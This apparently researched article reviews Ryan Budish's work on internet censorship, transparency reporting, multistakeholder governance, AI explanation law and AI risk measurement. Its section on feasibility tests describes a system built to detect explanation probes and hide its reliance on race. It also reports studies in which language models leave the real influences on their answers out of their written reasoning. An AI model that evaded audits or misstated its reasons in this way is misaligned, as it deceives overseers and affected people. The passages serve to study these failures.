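# Ryan Budish on AI Accountability, Explanation and Governance

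## Work at Harvard on internet censorship, surveillance and shared governance from 2011

Ryan Budish is a lawyer who worked for about ten years at Harvard's research center on the internet and society, then moved to public policy at Meta. His main contributions to AI governance are a 2017 working paper, written with lawyers and computer scientists, on when AI systems should have to explain their decisions, and a 2021 article of his own on how to measure the risks of AI.

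Budish earned his law degree at Harvard, where he was an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. According to a biography from the center, reproduced by the online database LittleSis, he clerked for Judge Karen Nelson Moore of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit and worked on privacy, media, technology and health care at the law firm Covington & Burling in Washington. He joined the center in 2011 as a fellow and as director of Herdict, a project that tracked unreachable websites. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later listed him as assistant research director and included artificial intelligence and cybersecurity among the subjects of projects he had led. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) lists him as the center's former assistant director for research.

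A gift from Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman paid for the founding of the Berkman Klein Center in 1997, and it was called the Berkman Center until 2016. Faculty, fellows, staff and outside affiliates run its projects on technology and society, often jointly with other institutions, so Budish wrote most of his work there with others. The main exception from these early years is a short 2013 essay on company transparency reports.

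### Herdict and the Iranian election of 2013

Herdict, an idea of Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, ran from 2007 to 2019. People who could not open a website reported it through a browser toolbar, by e-mail, on Twitter or on the project's site. Herdict combined the reports into a real-time map that visitors could sort by country, web address and date. The center's account, *Herdict*, compares the project with the OpenNet Initiative, an older academic effort that used technical tests to detect internet filtering, and calls Herdict's analysis "rougher, but more timely".

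A single report shows that one person could not open one site at one moment. Many such reports from one country, while the site loads normally elsewhere, are good evidence that something between those users and the site is blocking access. They do not identify the cause. Herdict collected reports of government filtering, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic) and any other blockage, all of which look much the same to the user.

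Budish used the method around Iran's presidential election of June 14, 2013. His essay on it, to which Priya Kumar contributed, appeared in Gasser, Faris and Heacock (2013), *Internet Monitor 2013*, the first annual report of Internet Monitor, a center project on what helps and hinders expression online. The US State Department and the MacArthur Foundation supported the project. ASL 19, an anti-censorship group, asked Iranians who used Psiphon, a tool for bypassing blocks, to send reports to Herdict. Between June 1 and July 1, Herdict received 3,533 reports from Iran, and 1,250 of them (35 percent) described a site as inaccessible.

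ASL 19 also surveyed 555 Iranian internet users from June 11 on, which gave Herdict something to check its own figures against. The project's blog post *Data Shows Internet Inaccessibility During Iranian Election* set the two side by side:

| Site | Herdict reports | Herdict: inaccessible | Survey: no access | Survey: limited access | Survey: normal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 249 | 49% | 18% | 70% | 7% |
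| Twitter | 41 | 88% | 14% | 39% | 3% |
| YouTube (in the survey, all video sites) | 69 | 61% | 29% | 55% | 4% |

Both sets of figures show very poor access, but they differ on Facebook. Half of the Herdict reports marked it as accessible, while only 7 percent of the people surveyed had normal access. Herdict attributed such gaps to the different scales. It offered two answers, accessible or inaccessible, while ASL 19 let people grade their connection, so a video service too slow to watch might count as inaccessible on one scale and limited on the other. The recruiting may also matter, because people who already used Psiphon could open a blocked page through it and honestly report that the page worked.

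The comparison between Iranian and foreign sites is more reliable. From June 11 on, 90 percent of the reports about sites ending in .ir, Iran's national domain, marked them as accessible, against 60 percent for all other sites. The survey showed a gap in the same direction. Only 73 of the 1,250 failures concerned .ir addresses, but that count means little by itself, since people may have tried few Iranian sites.

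The evidence on timing is mixed. Failures made up 47 percent of the reports on foreign sites in the first ten days of June, 39 percent between June 11 and June 15, and 40 percent after that, so the Herdict figures show no tightening around the vote. The survey did record a spike of failures on election day. For eight Iranian news sites, the share of failures fell from 26 percent immediately after the election to about 5 percent just over a week later.

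Budish concluded that Iran was becoming more proficient at censorship aimed at particular events. The news-site figures are consistent with blocks that come and go with an election, but they cover only one month. With no earlier month for comparison, they cannot show that Iran was improving. They also don't identify who did the blocking. Iran's communications minister, Mohammad Hassan Nami, gave better evidence of that when he acknowledged the restrictions, describing them as "security measures taken to preserve calm".

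Other researchers studied the same election through technical measurements. In *Internet Censorship in Iran*, Aryan, Aryan and Halderman tested the 500 most popular websites in each of 18 categories from inside a major Iranian internet provider. Because the list of sites was fixed, their results did not depend on what people chose to report. In *Information Controls* (2013), ASL19 and Psiphon used Psiphon's own data and found that interference with traffic rose and fell with political events, which supports Budish on timing better than his own reports do. Such measurements are harder to arrange than Herdict's reports, which needed only volunteers with a browser. Aryan and colleagues attributed the scarcity of earlier research to the lack of access to networks inside Iran and the personal risk to Iranians who take part.

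### Government requests for user data

Budish's other essay in *Internet Monitor 2013* was about a less secret kind of surveillance than the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programs, which former contractor Edward Snowden had revealed six months before the essay came out. Under the Stored Communications Act, American police could obtain a person's name, address, IP addresses, sign-on times and payment details from an online service with a subpoena, which no court has to approve. If they notified the person, they could also subpoena opened e-mails of any age and unopened ones more than 180 days old.

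The public could learn how often governments requested user data only from transparency reports, in which companies disclose the number of requests they receive. Google published the first one, which Budish dates to 2009. For 2012, it disclosed 16,407 requests from US law enforcement, covering 31,072 accounts. Budish added Microsoft's and Twitter's figures, for a total of 28,974 requests and 57,730 accounts.

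Budish had limited confidence in the sum. Facebook and Yahoo had combined ordinary criminal requests and national security requests in a single figure, a concession to the Obama administration in return for permission to disclose anything about the national security requests. Companies also defined basic terms such as "user" and "court order" differently. No company gave the detail about other countries that some gave about the United States, so readers could not tell from the reports how many countries used warrants.

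The Transparency Reporting Toolkit was meant to fix the second of these faults. The center built it with the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank, starting with company interviews in October 2013. Woolery, Budish and Bankston (2016), in *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit*, surveyed the reports of 43 US companies as they stood in the first half of 2015. Eight memos compared how companies classified legal demands, how they separated the content of messages from other data, and whether they told users about requests, among other practices. The memo on the subjects of requests found that some companies counted "users impacted", others "accounts affected" and others web addresses. A person with two accounts would be counted once under the first measure and twice under the second, so adding the companies' figures together would not give a meaningful total.

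A guide and template followed in December 2016. The template supplied model introductory text and ready-made tables for requests for user data, and the guide gave the reasons for choosing each practice. The toolkit's memos treat subpoenas as a separate category of legal process, alongside search warrants, wiretap orders, emergency requests and national security orders. Under the definition in Budish's 2013 essay, a subpoena needs no court approval, so a company that reports subpoenas and warrants as one number hides how many of the requests a judge reviewed.

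The center's *Announcing The Transparency Toolkit* quotes Budish's hope that the guide would "empower advocates for transparency within companies". This aim was modest and realistic, since companies were free to ignore the template. The toolkit also covered only requests from the US government, so it did not address his complaint about other countries. New America's *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* (2016) called the guide a work in progress and did not cover reports on content removal, copyright claims and breaches of terms of service. The team had also planned an online portal for mid-2016 where researchers could combine the standardized figures, but that December the list of the toolkit's components included only the memos and the guide. Nearly 50 US companies were already publishing reports by mid-2015, so the spread of the practice cannot be credited to the toolkit, and its success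 would have to be judged by whether reports became more alike.

### The 2015 study of multistakeholder groups

Staff from internet companies, academics and civil society groups developed the toolkit in meetings, and no government ordered it. Budish had already helped study this way of making rules. *Multistakeholder as Governance Groups* (Gasser, Budish and Myers West, 2015) defines multistakeholder governance, at its most basic, as involving representatives of multiple groups in both discussion and decision making. On internet questions, these groups are usually governments, companies, civil society, and the academic and technical communities. The study does not define the term further because scholars disagree about the details and the word's meaning varies between languages.

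Budish coordinated the research, which drew on an international network of academic centers. In May 2014 the centers chose twelve cases. Their researchers wrote up the cases from documents and interviews, put the drafts through several rounds of peer review, and met in October to work out what the cases had in common. The subjects ranged well beyond the internet. They included airlines and airports dividing up landing slots, the boards that manage the White Volta river in Ghana, the programmers who maintain Bitcoin, a commission of the German parliament, and the Brazilians who used open online platforms to draft an internet bill of rights. Budish was an author of two of the cases, one on the White Volta and the other on a series of Swiss roundtables about fiber-optic cable.

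Gasser and colleagues found no single model that worked everywhere. Their most useful finding is that inviting people makes a group more inclusive only if they have the means to take part. NETmundial, an April 2014 meeting in São Paulo on the future of internet governance, drew 930 participants from 110 countries. Its organizers secured travel money for poorer participants too late for many of them to change their plans. They also lacked the time and money to provide the multilingual support that people with little English needed in the online consultation. On the German commission, members who had staff and were paid for their time contributed more than those who volunteered on top of a job.

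Participants' knowledge was as unequal as their money. At the Swiss roundtables, local utility companies bargained with telecommunications firms that knew the industry far better. They agreed to lay four fibers to each home, but much of the utilities' share later sat unused, partly because the utilities had no experience of running networks and partly because Swisscom, the large incumbent, could negotiate licenses for the whole country at once. Money can close some of these gaps fairly quickly, but expertise takes longer to build. On the White Volta, building it meant first training teachers, who would then spend years training people to manage the water.

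The groups still finished their work. Most observers considered the Swiss roundtables a success, although some participants said the process had disenfranchised them. This suggests that open processes don't necessarily fail when they lack resources, but that better-equipped participants can have the most influence on the result.

Gasser and colleagues were just as reserved about transparency. The Swiss regulator closed its meetings because it thought companies would not compromise in public, and the German commission's open sessions did produce a good deal of political posturing. In Brazil, by contrast, the organizers required stakeholders to publish their comments under their own names and thought this helped them reach agreement. The researchers suspected that much depends on what participants are used to. Accountability also varied. When a legislature backed a group, votes and oversight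 could restrain it. Bitcoin's core developers answered to no legislature, but they were cautious because they knew unhappy users could copy the code and start a rival currency.

The selection of cases limits all of these findings. The centers picked only groups that had stayed viable, with no failed or differently structured groups for comparison. A feature common to the twelve groups may be just as common among groups that collapsed, and the study explicitly does not try to explain what causes failure. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, provided the study's seed funding and had an interest in how the debate over internet governance turned out. Later in 2015, the Berkman Klein Center published a shorter guide for people who convene such groups, with Budish as first author.

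### Encryption policy across borders

Several of the twelve groups had to work around decisions that governments had made for domestic reasons. Budish returned to such decisions in 2018 in *Encryption Policy and Its International Impacts*, a paper he wrote with Burkert and Gasser for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. The paper begins with the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI over a phone that the bureau could not unlock after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI eventually got into the phone, which forestalled proposals that would have changed the level of encryption in American consumer technology.

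*Encryption Policy And Its International Impacts* argues that changes to one country's encryption policy have effects in others, often unexpected ones, whether the country adopts one coherent policy or a set of conflicting measures. For example, if a manufacturer sells the same phone everywhere, weakening its encryption to satisfy one government weakens it for every buyer. The paper offers a conceptual model of how such effects spread and a set of factors for judging which are most likely. Budish (2018), introducing the paper on Lawfare, addressed it to policymakers, who could use the factors while a policy was still a proposal.

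## The 2017 paper on when AI systems should explain their decisions

A year before the encryption paper, Budish took part in a larger collaboration at Harvard that produced *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017). The paper is about when the law should require an AI system to explain a decision. Its lead authors were Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist, and Mason Kortz, who worked at the law school's Cyberlaw Clinic. They wrote it for a working group of ten lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists that included both of them and Budish. The group met more than a dozen times. The paper does not show who contributed which argument, so its conclusions are Budish's only in that he signed them with the others. The argument the paper is known for dates from November 2017. A revision of December 2019, marked as a working draft, has a different text and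 two more authors, Kate Scott and Adrian Weller.

People use the word "explanation" loosely. An engineer can explain how a bank's software works in general, much as a cook explains how to bake a cake, without mentioning any particular customer. Doshi-Velez and Kortz mean something narrower: a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. To be useful, it has to show how much a given input mattered, which means answering at least one of these questions:

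- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A list of factors is enough to check that a judge considered a child's interests in a custody case. Asking whether changing a factor would change the decision is more useful when information has both proper and improper uses. The paper's example is race in college admissions, which the US Supreme Court has since largely ruled out. Comparing similar cases tests consistency. For example, a bank may base loans on income, but it should not weigh income heavily for one applicant and lightly for a similar one.

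### When people owe an explanation

Explanations take time. A doctor who justified every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why only new doctors have to do this. Doshi-Velez and Kortz found that society demands an explanation when the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was wrong would be of some use, and there is some reason to suspect that it was.

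An investor may have to explain his strategy if he loses a client's money, but not if he loses only his own. A casino has nothing to gain from questioning a lucky roulette player, because it cannot recover the money and the situation will not recur. People may suspect a mistake because of a decision's inputs, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, or because of its result, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. The setting can also raise suspicion. Company directors have opportunities to enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, so people may want them to explain even decisions that look proper. These are matters of degree, and strong evidence of a mistake can justify asking for an explanation even when the harm is fairly minor.

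The conditions correspond roughly to US civil procedure. To bring a case, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can redress. The plaintiff must then produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer it. Beyond that, the law varies widely. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the injuries that a badly designed product causes however it arrived at the design, so its explanation is irrelevant. In most discrimination cases the plaintiff must offer evidence of intentional bias, but in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to make the defendant explain. Until California changed its law in 1969, couples had to prove adultery, desertion or a similar wrong to get a divorce. Now every state lets them divorce without giving a specific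 reason.

The contrast is sharpest between judges and juries. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, but can rule on a request for a hearing with little explanation. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One justification is that public scrutiny might push jurors toward popular but legally incorrect verdicts, and another is that challenges to their reasoning would slow the courts.

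The law doesn't require juries to explain their verdicts, even though a guilty verdict can meet all three conditions: it has an enormous effect on someone else, an appeal could correct it, and the defendant may have good grounds to suspect a mistake. The paper acknowledges that no condition is decisive and attributes some of the variation in when the law requires explanations to historical accident. This leaves no single human standard for AI, so lawmakers have to decide which human a system is replacing.

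### Explanation without opening the system

The paper's central technical claim is that explanation differs from transparency. Describing the flow of bits through a computer would be as unhelpful as describing the signals between a loan officer's neurons. An investigator can instead change the inputs and watch the output. If a lender's software gives a different answer when only the applicant's race changes, then race played a role, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz consider that a legally sufficient explanation. The lender may want to find out whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was responsible, but it need not tell the court, so it keeps its trade secrets.

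Two ideas from computer science, local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness, make this more exact. A local explanation covers one decision rather than the system's overall behavior, since one applicant may be rejected for payment history and another for income. An explanation is counterfactually faithful if it still predicts the system's output when the inputs change slightly. If a person is told that her income was decisive and she then earns more, she can reasonably expect a different answer.

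The proposal is to build the explanation system separately from the AI system. For an AI system f and a case x, the explanation system supplies a human-readable rule, e_x, that takes the same inputs as f. In one common method, which AIhub's *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2021) describes, e_x is a simple linear model that imitates a neural network near x, so anyone can read the importance of each input from the linear model's weights. The rule is faithful if e_x(x') = f(x') for every x' that differs only slightly from x.

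In an invented example, f refuses a loan to an applicant who earns $47,000 a year and missed two payments last year. The explanation system supplies a rule, e_x, which predicts refusal for anyone who missed a payment last year and earns less than $50,000, and approval for everyone else. A tester makes 200 copies of her application with slightly different incomes and payment records, and runs each through f and e_x. They agree on 188, so the rule is faithful 188/200 = 94 percent of the time. All 12 disagreements involve incomes between $49,000 and $50,000, where f approves the loan but the rule predicts a refusal.

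The tester now changes only the income, to $51,000, and keeps the same two missed payments. The rule predicts approval and f approves, which is good evidence that income was decisive. The tester then restores the original income and changes only the applicant's neighborhood. The rule does not mention neighborhoods, so it still predicts a refusal, but f approves. The rule left out something important, possibly a stand-in for race, and the 94 percent score did not reflect the omission because none of the 200 copies had a different address. A faithfulness score is therefore only as reliable as someone's choice of which changes to test.

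Such a score would let regulators require a system to be explainable in a certain share of cases, or in certain kinds of cases, and let it use more complicated logic in the rest. Doshi-Velez and Kortz also expected separating the two systems to allow companies to specialize in explanation. In August 2018 Doshi-Velez's lab received $135,000 to help turn broad requirements for interpretability into working technology, according to the Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative's *AI Initiative Supporting Prototypes Linking Legal and Technical Interpretability*.

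### Protected traits, late questions and missing records

The loan example is easy because income and missed payments already mean something to people. A self-driving car takes in pixels, and a hospital system may take in tens of thousands of variables that a doctor would sum up as "sepsis". Engineers can train a system to translate its inputs into such terms, but they generally need many labeled examples. According to the paper, this poses relatively few difficulties if a law or regulation lists the relevant terms in advance. Even then, some tests are awkward. To check whether a security camera treats men and women differently, for example, the tester needs a second face that matches the first in every way except gender.

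Race and age are harder to handle. If a human decision-maker never learned an applicant's race, people usually assume that race played no part. That assumption fails for AI, because a system can infer age, gender or social class from shopping habits or medical visits. Deleting the race column from the data does not stop the system from building a proxy for race, and nobody can detect the proxy without knowing people's race. Doshi-Velez and Kortz conclude that the law must let companies collect data on the traits it forbids them to use, but only for testing. Without that restriction, an organization might prove that its software ignores race while an employee looks up the same data and combines it with the software's recommendation.

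In a lawsuit, the parties often learn which terms matter only after the disputed decision was made. A human witness can answer a new question on the spot, but an AI system may need new training data first. For example, no one can find the proxies for age if age was never recorded. The paper suggests that the company could quickly train a proxy or the two sides could agree on one, perhaps through a third party. Courts also have older remedies for missing evidence. They can assume the worst about the party that should have had it, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

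A similar problem arises when the system keeps no record of a decision. A doctor who wrote nothing down can still give her reasons when a patient sues, but software may have deleted its inputs to save space or protect privacy. Its designers must therefore decide in advance whether to keep the records needed to explain its decisions. If they store the inputs and intermediate steps, the record can be exact, unlike human memory. The paper adds in parentheses that checking this may require transparency. This concession is larger than its placement suggests, because an outsider who cannot verify that the company preserved the right inputs, or that the system under test is the one that made the decision, has to take the company's word for it.

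### Statistics, proof and the recommendation of 2017

Explanation is only one way to hold an AI system accountable. Statistical evidence can show that an automated landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some discrimination is visible only in such totals. But totals cannot show whether a particular woman would have got her loan if she were a man, and they are available only after some bad outcomes have happened. Theoretical guarantees are stronger than statistical evidence. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved things about it, and a lottery is fair if it follows a fair procedure, although nobody can explain why a particular ticket won. But a proof requires a problem that can be stated completely in formal terms, which rules out most real settings. Explanation is best suited to cases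 where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz recommended that "for the present" AI systems should meet a similar standard of explanation to humans. In their view, if the law would require a person to explain a decision, it should require the same when software makes it, so that nobody can avoid giving an explanation by using a machine. Where a person would owe no explanation, developers should not have to spend money on one. They admitted that the requirement would take engineering time and computing power, which would be hardest on small companies, and might lead companies to choose a worse system because it is easier to explain. They would accept a slightly less accurate loan system in return for proof that it does not discriminate, but they would not require a toaster to explain why it judged the bread to be done.

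This recommendation is cautious, and Budish and his co-authors wanted lawmakers to revisit it from time to time because there was little data on the actual costs. It rests on a bolder claim, that explanations of the kind the law requires are generally feasible. The paper contains no experiment and supports this claim by citing existing methods and reasoning about how AI systems work.

### Tests of the feasibility claim

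In 2020, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, challenged explanations produced after the fact. LIME is a popular tool that works much like e_x: it makes altered copies of a case, runs them through the system and fits a simple model to the results. Many of the copies look unlike any real person, and the researchers trained a detector to recognize them. They then built a deliberately racist system from the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. It predicted reoffending from race alone when given a real record, but switched to an irrelevant feature the researchers had added when given one of LIME's copies. LIME had correctly ranked race as the most important factor before the researchers added this switch, but afterward it ranked the irrelevant feature first. SHAP, another widely used tool, could also be fooled, though less easily.

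A rule e_x could therefore match f on every altered copy and still give a false account of how f treats real people. This matters most in a lawsuit, where the company has a motive to cheat. Testing with realistic cases is the obvious defense, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* shows that an outside auditor who sees only a limited set of decisions may find too few of them near any one case to check the explanation there. Publishing the model would solve this, but companies with valuable models would resist. The trade secrets that the 2017 proposal protects thus make its explanations hard to verify, unless a court or regulator can query the system freely.

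Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using a separate explanation system. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and one that always agreed could replace the original. Rudin proposes using models that people can understand from the start. One example predicts rearrest with three short rules about age, sex and prior offenses, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that draws on 130 or more factors. If this holds generally, the trade-off between accuracy and explanation that worried the working group often does not exist.

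Her argument is weaker against a local explanation, which can match f perfectly around one applicant but be useless for everyone else, so it could not replace f. But for loans, bail and similar decisions, where the data fit in a table and each column means something, she is probably right that a lender should first have to show that a simple model will not work. Her approach helps less with images and language, where nobody has three short rules that work.

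Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not be satisfying. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. A faithful explanation addresses only the first problem. It might reveal that a lender refuses people who shop late at night without showing the applicant why that should matter. Regulators have accepted some of this criticism. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the checklist in *Task 3 build* to ask organizations to recognize that add-on explanation tools give an incomplete picture of an opaque model, and to make this clear to the people who receive its decisions.

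Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be the real ones, a problem the working group did not anticipate. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

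Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested for a different failure that year, without planting hints, and found much lower rates. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the same question with the two reversed. Some models answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two results are compatible, since a model can be consistent and still omit what influenced its answers. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages now matter less than the methods.

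Both experiments count against the working group's view that AI systems, unlike people, feel no social pressure and don't suffer from the biases that make human explanations unreliable. A model that defers to a professor and then leaves the professor out of its stated reasoning behaves rather like a person rationalizing. The experiments also support the group's better idea, explanation by outside testing. The researchers detected the problem by changing one input and observing the effect on the answer, which is the test for counterfactual faithfulness. Such testing remains feasible for language models, and a model's own account of its reasons can't replace it.

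### The right to an explanation in European law

The working group wrote during a dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, created a right to explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Babic and Cohen (2024), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read these words as a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They argued that the articles promised only a general description of the system, and that the one passage about explaining a particular decision was in the regulation's nonbinding preamble. Doshi-Velez and Kortz were closer to this second view, holding that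 the final text required explanation only in very limited contexts.

The difference matters to people like the Uber driver described in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2022). He had worked for two years with high ratings when Uber's software flagged his account and the company dismissed him. Uber told him only that he was accused of "fraudulent activities", and he sued. A general description of fraud detection would not have helped him much, since he needed to know what in his own record had triggered the flag.

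The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the system used their personal data to reach the result, and that handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is the second question on the working group's list.

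The court's position on trade secrets was less accommodating than the 2017 paper's. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This helps solve the verification problem, because someone independent can examine the withheld information when an explanation seems doubtful.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right, which also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI. It applies to most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those used for credit scoring. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organization that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so someone refused credit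 by a fully automated system would still rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has since postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The European Commission originally proposed delaying the rules that classify these systems, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right may therefore already exist in law, but people will probably struggle to use it before the classification rules apply.

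## Advising policymakers and arguing about AI risk, 2017 to 2021

In August 2018, Budish published a post about his recent conversations with policymakers. He wrote that many regulators wanted "practical steps to begin to close some of the many gaps they see" rather than a grand framework for AI (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Helping Global Policymakers Navigate AI’s Challenges and Opportunities*, 2018).

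The post belonged to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the center and the MIT Media Lab launched in 2017. The initiative aimed to promote the use of AI for the public good through research and training, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Embracing AI for the Social Good* (2018). Harvard Law School put the initial funding at $27 million. GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. Etulain, Barry and Horváth counted $26 million in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022) and did not list Pallotta. The initiative awarded roughly $23 million, of which $14.5 million went to the two founding institutions.

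Budish helped write practical steps for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance*, Gasser, Budish and Ashar (2018) wrote that a comprehensive framework was not yet realistic, because there was little good evidence of AI's effects and researchers were still working out what to ask. They suggested, for example, that governments hire engineers for short "tours of duty", since governments could not match private salaries.

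Budish and Gasser were also invited experts in a group at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, according to its list of participants. The group's work informed the OECD's AI principles, adopted on May 22, 2019. Budish later joined the OECD's wider network of AI experts and, according to his profile there, contributed to a UN plan for AI. These records don't show which ideas were his.

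### The missing definition of risk

Budish's own views are much clearer in *AI's Risky Business*, which he wrote alone and published in a University of Maryland law journal in August 2021. He credits Urs Gasser with first inspiring it. In June 2020, the Berkman Klein Center had posted his short piece on a related subject, the European Commission's use of risk in AI governance.

By then, governments, companies and advocacy groups had issued more than 160 sets of AI principles. A team at the center led by Jessica Fjeld had surveyed 35 of the most significant and found eight common themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology. Budish reviewed those 35 and a few newer documents, and found that nearly a third made risk central. None of them adequately explained how to define and measure risk under uncertainty.

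The Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now prepared with others, uses the word "risk" 28 times in 16 pages but does little more than urge organizations to identify and reduce it. Canada's directive on automated decisions is much more detailed and sorts systems into four levels of impact. It describes moderate effects as likely to be short-term and reversible, and high ones as ongoing and potentially difficult to reverse, but it gives officials little help in deciding which description fits a new system.

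### Two approaches to measuring risk

The quantitative approach covers only what scientists can measure or model. Experts first estimate how likely a harm is and how serious it would be (risk assessment), and politicians then decide what to do about it (risk management). Separating these stages is meant to protect the science from political pressure and leave value judgments to people with the authority to make them.

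The qualitative approach also uses scientific data, but it adds the values and judgments of the people affected. They take part from the first step, which is deciding what counts as a risk.

Budish prefers the qualitative approach, partly because he thinks some risks cannot be calculated. He draws on a 2008 article about nanotechnology by Gary Marchant, Douglas Sylvester and Kenneth Abbott, who found no accepted test methods or validated data for estimating its risks. Budish thinks the same is true of AI, because it changes quickly, people use it for many purposes, and a system that works well for one population may harm another.

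The best reply comes from a 2010 OECD report that he cites. If a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, an expert can assign one to an event that has never happened. The number is subjective, but other people can see it, dispute it and revise it when new evidence arrives. Budish answers by citing Ortwin Renn, a prominent scholar of risk, and his co-authors, who argue that many risks cannot be calculated from probability and effects alone. They may well be right, but this shows only that the number is incomplete. Budish also tends to equate quantification with certainty. A forecast of 10 percent expresses uncertainty precisely, and it may be more honest than calling a risk "moderate".

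His other objection is stronger. Even when experts can calculate a risk, they have to make political judgments to do so. In one of his examples, an estimate of the climate harm from American emissions depends heavily on whether it includes harm to people in other countries, and no climate model can settle that.

The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose an employer with 10,000 qualified applicants, 1,000 of them from a minority, is choosing between two hiring tools. The first wrongly rejects 200 people, or 2 percent of each group. The second wrongly rejects only 150, but 120 of them are from the minority, so it wrongly rejects 12 percent of that group and about 0.3 percent of everyone else. The second tool is safer if risk means the expected number of wrongful rejections, but the first is probably safer if risk includes the unequal treatment of a minority. Both tools' error rates are known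 exactly, so better data would not resolve the disagreement.

Budish argues that the precautionary principle does not resolve this problem either, because officials must decide what counts as a risk before they can take precautions against it. Broadly, the principle says that governments should protect people without waiting for complete scientific knowledge. Maciej Kuziemski proposed it for AI in 2018. Some versions would halt a dangerous activity whatever the cost, while others would weigh costs against benefits.

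### The dispute over hormone-treated beef

Budish's main example is a trade dispute from the 1990s. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires countries to base such measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". The dispute was largely about what that assessment could include.

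The WTO panel that first heard the case took the quantitative view in 1997 and ruled against the ban. It held that a risk assessment was a scientific examination of data and studies, and that social value judgments belonged to the later stage of risk management. It also found no evidence that EU institutions had considered the studies they cited when they adopted the measures in 1981 and 1988.

The EU appealed, and in January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's narrow definition. It held that a risk assessment could include factors that laboratory methods cannot quantify, because the assessment concerns the danger to health "in the real world where people live and work and die". It also dropped the requirement to show that officials had considered the studies at the time.

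The EU still lost because the Appellate Body found that its studies did not support the ban. The studies indicated that the hormones could pose a general cancer risk, but they did not examine the specific risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle. Budish writes that the appeal vacated the panel's decision, which could suggest that the ban survived. He later says, correctly, that the Appellate Body also found the ban improper, but for different reasons.

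The case is good evidence that a respected tribunal can accept unquantifiable factors as part of a risk assessment. It is weaker evidence that accepting them changes decisions, since the ban still failed under the wider definition and the EU still had to produce relevant science. Budish acknowledges in a footnote that the Appellate Body was interpreting one treaty and was not trying to define risk assessment in general.

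### Why Budish expected numbers to win

Scholars in several fields had moved toward qualitative measures, but Budish feared that AI governance would rely on quantitative ones. People who build and regulate AI want to know what to do, and a risk score at least seemed to offer an answer. He thought that law, ethics and human rights had not provided one. Only one of the 160 or so sets of principles, Canada's directive, was an enforceable law or regulation. Ethical principles were too abstract, and courts had not yet worked out what human rights require of AI.

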